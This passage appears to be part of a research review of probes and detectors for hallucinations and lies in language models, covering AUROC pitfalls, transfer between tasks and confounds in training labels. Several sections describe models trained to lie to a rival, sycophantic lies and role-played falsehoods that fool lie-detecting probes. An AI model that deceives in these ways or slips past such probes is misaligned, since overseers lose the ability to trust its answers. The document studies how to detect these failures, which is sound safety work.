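The two papers probably calculate token probability differently. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 64.25 for token probability on POPE, compared with 93.30 in the later paper. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula, a model with an accuracy of 82.6% can't score below a², or 0.68, even if its confidence is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues average over all the tokens in a response, so tokens after the "Yes" or "No" may have diluted the signal. Their description of the labels also appears to contain a mistake, since it calls "Yes" the hallucinated response when the correct answer is yes.

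The position of a measurement can matter just as much. Before the model receives a forced answer, its next-token probabilities are the same whichever answer the researchers choose, so their entropy can't separate the two answers and should have an AUROC of 50%. Wang and colleagues report 80.14% for entropy with LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, so they probably measured it one position later. Comparisons between detectors are more reliable when the results come from one paper and use the same labels, tokens and data splits.

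### How many flags are correct

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if hallucinations are rare. Suppose 2% of tokens are hallucinated, and the detector flags 90% of them along with 10% of the faithful ones. In 10,000 tokens, it flags 180 of the 200 hallucinated tokens and 980 of the 9,800 faithful ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. On a benchmark where half the tokens are hallucinated, 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

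In general, with h as the share of hallucinated tokens, r as the recall and f as the share of faithful tokens flagged,

precision = hr / (hr + (1 − h)f)

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more hallucinations. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same variance, the detector in this example has an AUROC of about 0.965, which matches the Role-Break detector's average on POPE. The table shows how this hypothetical detector performs as the threshold rises, assuming 2% of tokens are hallucinated.

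| Faithful tokens flagged | Hallucinations caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 16% |
| 1% | 59% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 86% |

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Many false alarms could be acceptable if a program rechecks flagged nouns against the image without showing the flags to the reader, but a reader who sees a warning on every tenth correct word would soon ignore the warnings.

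The share of hallucinated tokens also depends on the model. For Qwen3-VL, the AUPRC of near-chance detectors on COCO captions is 7 to 9, compared with about 21 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. If a newer model makes fewer errors, a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

### Errors the model makes with confidence

Detectors may do worst on errors that come from associations the model has learned. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling an association, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may have learned to connect Barack Obama with Chicago, which helps it answer where he studied but can also lead it to say he was born there. When asked about an unfamiliar person, the model has no such association and has to guess.

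In one study, researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual statements to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the tokens that name the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

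They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers, and also tested how well the probability of the answer separates them. The table shows the AUROC.

| Input | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
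| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

All the methods work well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. The attention result follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They called an error associated when the answer depended strongly on attention to the subject. Correct answers also depend strongly on it, so attention is unlikely to separate the two. They acknowledge this overlap, but in a more independent check, corrupting the hidden states at the subject or at the last token also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers.

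Associated errors are still partly detectable. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, and the last-token probe used only the last layer, which is often not the best one. But a probe that reaches 0.93 on one kind of error and 0.69 on another will have a misleading overall score if the test contains few of the harder kind.

This matters in practice because associated errors are more common on popular topics. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about 29% of its errors were associated. For the least viewed subjects, about 1% of its errors were associated. A benchmark full of obscure people would therefore make a detector look better than it is on questions about well-known people.

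Models sometimes make confident errors even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that in one test of a Mistral model, about 20% of the hallucinations that occurred despite such knowledge had a probability above 0.5. *HACK* (2025) calls this phenomenon certainty misalignment and also finds it in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

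*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution: changing the question and seeing how the answer changes. In the paper's example, a model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model picks him anyway, possibly because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

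The detector removes the keyword that most affects the choice between the two candidate answers and runs the model again. The model often switches to the right answer if its first one was wrong, but tends to become undecided if its first one was right. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists for which the model had the necessary knowledge.

The experiments also support part of Cheang and colleagues' argument. Neutralising a keyword shifted the model's preference between the candidates by about as much when its answer was correct (0.500) as when it was wrong (0.453). Relying on a strong association is therefore not in itself a sign of error. Tong and colleagues get a better signal by intervening, but unlike a probe, their method needs extra runs of the model and a second candidate answer.

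Both studies used text questions, so we don't know how many object hallucinations in captions are of this kind. POPE's adversarial questions may be the closest equivalent, since they ask about absent objects that are strongly associated with the scene, such as a refrigerator missing from a kitchen. Flipping answers gained almost nothing on those questions.

### Probes that learn a substitute for the truth

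A probe trained to recognise correct answers may instead learn to recognise answers that the model judges correct. The two usually coincide, so an ordinary test can't show which one the probe has learned. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four text-only models answer questions about mathematics and films and then judge whether their own answers were correct. Lu then compared correct answers that a model judged wrong with wrong answers that it judged correct.

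A probe can get a perfect score and still miss the model's own mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for answers the model endorses and −2 for answers it rejects. Correct, endorsed answers are at (1, 2) and wrong, rejected ones at (−1, −2). The difference between them is (2, 4), and a probe with these weights separates the two groups perfectly. But it gives a correct, rejected answer a score of 2 − 8 = −6 and a wrong, endorsed one a score of −2 + 8 = 6. The wrong answer scores higher because the model's judgement affects the hidden state more than correctness does.

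Lu found this pattern in real models. Beyond the early layers, scoring answers by the difference between correct answers the model endorsed and wrong answers it rejected usually ranked wrong answers it endorsed above correct answers it rejected. Lu selected questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident judgements, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are in normal use. They do show that a probe can fail on the errors a user most needs it to catch, which are those that asking the model to check its answer wouldn't reveal.

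*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) contains a more extreme case. In its game, a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one and would pass any validation test on further conversations with allies.

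Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave every rival a false answer. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. It ranked almost every pair backwards, so its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true value on the same hidden states, so they still contained information about it.

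In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified all the held-out ally conversations correctly. On the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, a difference that their perfect validation accuracy did not reveal.

This game is simpler than detecting hallucinations. The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, and some models trained on the same game did not show the reversal. But the problem with the training labels doesn't depend on these details, because if two properties always agree in the data, we can't tell from a probe's score on that data which one it has learned.

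For 86.4% of the questions in POPE, the hallucinated token is also the answer that LLaVA-1.5-7B would have rejected. For the rest, about 1,200 of the 9,000, the model would have chosen the hallucinated token. Testing a probe on only these questions can therefore show whether it detects hallucinations or rejected answers. Its AUROC should be above 0.5 in the first case and below 0.5 in the second.

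## Does a probe trained on one kind of error detect another?

Probes often detect errors in tasks that resemble their training data, but many do little better than chance on other tasks. Training on many kinds of error helps but doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch a new kind. Wang and colleagues report no transfer between benchmarks for the Role-Break detector, so its scores apply only to tasks that have labelled examples.

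### How to test transfer

In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on another without any new training labels. The most useful baseline is a probe trained on the second dataset. Comparing the transferred probe's scores on the two datasets can mislead, because the second may be harder.

A probe can fail on new data because it ranks the tokens wrongly or because its threshold no longer fits. Suppose the faithful tokens in a new dataset score 2 and 3, the hallucinated ones score 4 and 5, and the old threshold is 0. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the probe flags every token. A few new labels would be enough to move the threshold, but correcting a wrong ranking would require new weights.

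The Role-Break detector might well rank tokens wrongly on a new task, though this is an inference, not a test result. The overall link between image attention and hallucination reverses between POPE and COCO captions, so weights learned on one could have the wrong sign on the other. In an invented example, hallucination raises the share of a head's attention on the image by one standard deviation on yes/no questions and lowers it by the same amount in captions. A probe trained on the questions using only this head would have an AUROC of 0.76 on the questions and 0.24 on the captions. However, the full probe has thousands of weights, and many heads may respond in the same direction on both tasks.

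### Detectors that recognise the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions from supplied passages, summarise news and describe businesses from structured data. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

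A rule that flags every business description and nothing else reaches an AUROC of 0.71 on this collection. ReDeEP, a detector that combines the attention of copying heads with a measure of how much the feed-forward blocks change the model's internal state, reaches 0.73. Within single tasks, ReDeEP scores 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. The combined score is higher than any of these because it also includes pairs of answers from different tasks, and ranking business descriptions above everything else puts most of those pairs in the right order.

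A probe can easily recognise the task. The business data is in JSON format, and a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state identified these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. On POPE and AMBER, teacher forcing prevents task recognition from raising a probe's score, because it balances the two classes within every question.

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where LLaMA-2-7B answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The table shows the AUROC they report. A random forest combines many decision trees. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a hidden state into a list of feature values, most of them zero.

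| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD, trained on SQuAD | SQuAD, trained on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | – | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

None of the detectors did much better than chance when moved to a different dataset. ReDeEP scored the same on SQuAD wherever its settings came from, so it seems to fail on that dataset altogether. Its results on Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied documents, are clearer evidence of a transfer problem. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.62 when its settings came from Dolly and 0.50 when they came from RAGTruth.

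The logistic regression result may exaggerate the failure. The probe's AUROC is often identical to its recall, which suggests that Dubanowska and colleagues computed the AUROC from yes/no decisions instead of scores. After the move to SQuAD, its F1 averaged over both classes was 0.33, which is what a detector gets on a balanced test set if it gives every answer the same label. The probe may therefore have ranked the answers better than its AUROC of 0.514 suggests and failed because of its threshold. SAPLMA is better evidence of poor ranking because its AUROC must have been computed from scores. It flagged every answer, so yes/no decisions would have given an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the reported value is different.

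### Different weights for different tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that hallucination changes a model's internal state differently in each task. If so, moving the threshold won't help. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of a model's own answers, using SQuAD, three sets of factual questions, a set of biology questions and two sets of mathematics problems. A language model judged whether each answer was correct.

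In the main experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred between the sets of factual questions but generally failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics. Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' weights and found a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the factual sets. Probes with more similar weights tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

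"Orthogonal" overstates these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional hidden state would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Two probes with a low cosine can still use the same signal. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, but they produce identical scores if the two measurements are always equal.

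Probes trained with an L1 penalty had the same problem. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of their inputs, but the overlap may be low only because L1 selection is unstable. The transfer scores are better evidence that the tasks differ.

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, where they did substantially worse than probes trained on that task. Sixteen small neural networks, with another layer choosing which to use for each answer, did no better than a linear probe. Even the best weighted sum of the other six probes, found using labels from the seventh task, did worse than a probe trained on that task.

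However, a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks performed nearly as well as the seven specialised ones. The directions are therefore not "irreconcilable", as Azizian and colleagues conclude. One set of weights can work for all seven tasks if the training data includes each of them.

A cautious threshold is a poor substitute for labels from the new task. Azizian and colleagues tried to make a probe accept fewer than 30% of wrong answers as correct on an unseen task. They used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled calibration examples, and a multi-task version of it.

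| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 24% |

These figures are averages. With the default threshold, the share of wrong answers accepted reached 69% at the 80th percentile. The multi-task version kept this share to 23%, but it rejected about three quarters of the right answers.

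### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data would help. They trained a small probe on the output of each of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 attention heads and picked the one or two most accurate heads for each of 41 datasets. They then trained a final probe on the joined outputs of the chosen heads.

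The eight test datasets covered three other kinds of task: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. The table shows the average accuracy on them, where guessing would give 50%. The mean-difference probe works like Lee and colleagues' simplest classifier.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
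| The same, plus related datasets | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus the test dataset's own training examples | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on TruthfulQA but only 54.4% accurate on other datasets. Training on 41 datasets recovered much of the lost accuracy. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. But the probe still got nearly a third of its judgements wrong, and simply asking the model whether the answer was correct gave 64.8% accuracy. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the best probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than asking the model.

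Head outputs transferred better than whole-layer activations by at least three points. This agrees with Chuang and colleagues' transfer result for lookback ratios.

Liu and colleagues used wrong answers that were supplied to the model rather than its own mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for many of the datasets, in both training and test tasks, so a probe could transfer partly because it has learned the style of these answers.

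In the table, logistic regression also benefits much more than the mean difference from examples of the test dataset. The earlier example of two correlated heads suggests why. The best probe in that example subtracted one head to cancel the noise they shared. Suppose a new task has the same shift but no correlation between the heads. The table compares the AUROC of the two probes.

| Weights | Original task | New task |
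|---|---|---|
| Best weights for the original task | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Mean difference | 0.76 | 0.76 |

When there is no shared noise to cancel, subtracting the second head only adds that head's own noise. The Role-Break detector may have the same weakness if it uses some heads to correct for a benchmark's particular prompts or caption lengths.

### From yes/no questions to captions

Zhang and colleagues trained VIB-Probe on the head outputs of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, using the POPE subset about common objects. They then tested it on the other yes/no questions and on generated text. They report that its performance dropped less than that of the competing detectors. For example, the hidden-state probe's performance fell by 32.4% on M-HalDetect.

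Much of that fall is probably due to M-HalDetect being harder than POPE, rather than to transfer. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the hidden-state probe separately on each benchmark, its AUROC was 18% lower on M-HalDetect (77.18) than on POPE (94.68), and its AUPRC was 26% lower. To measure how much transfer lowers performance, we would need to compare the POPE-trained VIB-Probe with one trained on M-HalDetect.

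A test with altered images makes a fairer comparison because the task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues rotated the test images, blurred them or changed their brightness, without changing the correct labels. The table shows each detector's AUROC.

| Detector | POPE, original | POPE, altered | COCO, original | COCO, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 94.7 | 76.9 | 72.3 | 63.2 |
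| DHCP | 94.9 | 84.8 | 74.1 | 66.4 |
| VIB-Probe | 96.5 | 88.8 | 75.2 | 73.8 |

VIB-Probe's performance dropped the least on both benchmarks. This could be due to its compression step or to the head outputs it reads. Testing a linear probe on the same head outputs would help separate these explanations. The results also provide little evidence about the Role-Break detector, because it uses attention shares, which may change differently from head outputs when the task or image changes.

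### Invented names, dates and citations

The strongest transfer results come from probes trained on long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates and citations in models' answers as supported or not. They then trained linear probes on hidden states near the top of each model.

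Linear probes trained only on long answers did almost as well on short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B as probes trained on trivia, with an AUROC less than 0.05 lower. On long answers, probes trained on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they were trained on. Long answers contain many kinds of detail and mix true and false statements, which may be why training on them transfers better.

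Probes trained on a mixture of long answers and trivia also worked on medical answers (HealthBench) and mathematical solutions (MATH), neither of which was in the training data. The table compares their AUROC with that of semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. LongFact consists of factual questions similar to those in the training data.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy | Llama-3.3-70B, probe | Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy |
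|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 | 0.719 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.654 | 0.873 | 0.604 |
| MATH | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The medical result is almost identical to the LongFact result, but the same labelling method produced the labels for both. In a check on 100 passages with deliberately inserted errors, the method found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. If the method tends to flag certain kinds of detail, a probe can learn to flag the same kinds and score well on both datasets.

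The mathematics result avoids this problem because its labels depend on whether a solution is correct. But Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token, so longer solutions had more chances to get a high score. If longer solutions are also wrong more often, length could explain part of the result.

A probe for one model can also be trained on labelled answers from another. Mistral-Small-24B's probe did about as well when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on answers from Mistral itself, with AUROCs within 0.02. A probe could also judge another model's text after its own model processed that text, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. For both tests, Obeso and colleagues used a stronger detector that also trains small adapters inside the model.

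Neither case involved moving a probe's weights from one model to another, so the arbitrary numbering of attention heads doesn't prevent sharing labels between models. Someone building a Role-Break detector for a new model could feed that model labelled captions from an older one, record the new model's attention shares and train new probe weights. But the probe would learn from another model's errors, as most probes trained on M-HalDetect do.

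### Can general and specific directions coexist?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that hidden states contain some directions that separate true from false in many domains and others that work in only a few or just one. A probe trained on one domain may learn a mixture of these directions and fail in other domains, even if a more general direction exists.

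One study trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Yet a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each as the best specialised probe.

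The probes also scored about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. This failure depends partly on the labels, because Ying and colleagues counted the true statement in each pair as the lie, since it goes against what the user expects. A probe that detected literal truth perfectly would therefore rank every pair backwards and score 0.

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues used a cosine similarity that takes into account how the measurements vary together. For weights a from one task and b from another, with S as the covariance matrix of the second task's data,

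c = a′Sb / (√(a′Sa) × √(b′Sb))

This solves the problem with the ordinary cosine. If two measurements are always equal, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) now have a similarity of 1. Across pairs of datasets, c accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but the earlier formulas supply much of one. If b contains the best weights for the second task, then b = S⁻¹D and a′Sb = a′D, which is the difference that the transferred probe produces between the two classes' average scores. With normally distributed measurements and the same covariance matrix in both classes, the transferred probe's AUROC is

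AUROC = Φ(c√(J/2))

where J is the separation that the best probe achieves on the second task. If that probe has an AUROC of 0.95, a transferred probe scores about 0.79 when c is 0.5, exactly 0.5 when c is zero, and about 0.21 when c is −0.5. Ying and colleagues used the covariance of all the data instead of the covariance within each class, which changes the shape of this curve but not its direction.

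A close relationship between c and transfer therefore follows from the algebra and isn't independent evidence for the proposal. Calculating c also requires b, which requires labels from the second task. So c can explain why a transfer failed, but a user can't use it to predict how a probe will do on a task without labels.

A probe trained on several domains can work in all of them even if they share no signal. In a hypothetical example, a hidden state consists of three numbers. In domain A, the first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the other two are zero. Domain B encodes truth the same way in the second number, and domain C in the third. A probe trained on A and B could have weights of (1, 1, 0), which separate true from false perfectly in both domains but give every statement in C the same score.

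Transfer to a domain left out of training is a better test. Probes pass it on the five kinds of statement, which supports a shared signal, although all the statements are short and a single language model wrote four of the five sets. Azizian and colleagues' probes did much worse on the task left out, while Liu and colleagues' probes still did modestly better than asking the model.

The proposal fits all of these results. But it allows directions of any generality, so it would also fit many other patterns and doesn't predict which new errors a probe will detect.

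Further training of the model can also affect transfer. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.59 in the chat version. A probe that transfers well may therefore need retesting after a model update, even if the model's design stays the same.

### When a model plays a role

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. The dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models and 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each question has a correct answer from the model as an ordinary assistant and a false one from the model in character.

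A probe could separate these answers just by detecting the character's prompt, so the researchers also made a version in which both answers follow that prompt and only the answer differs. Many of the probes failed on the dataset, especially in this version.

To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three more tests in which the false answer has a property that usually belongs to the true one. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one. In the second, the false answer matches the private belief of the character the model is playing. In the third, only the false answer follows a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets. Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests.

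A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts plus examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction, passed all three and gave the best overall results. Linear probes can therefore handle these cases, and the training data seems to explain much of the earlier failure.

A probe that fails to detect lying may still detect hallucination, and vice versa, because the two problems differ. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answers correctly as an ordinary assistant, so it had the right answer available when it lied. A hallucinating model often lacks the right answer.

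The test with more probable false answers is still relevant to POPE, because most of POPE's forced errors are answers the model would not have given on its own. Training a probe on more questions where the model assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one would make it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting improbable answers.
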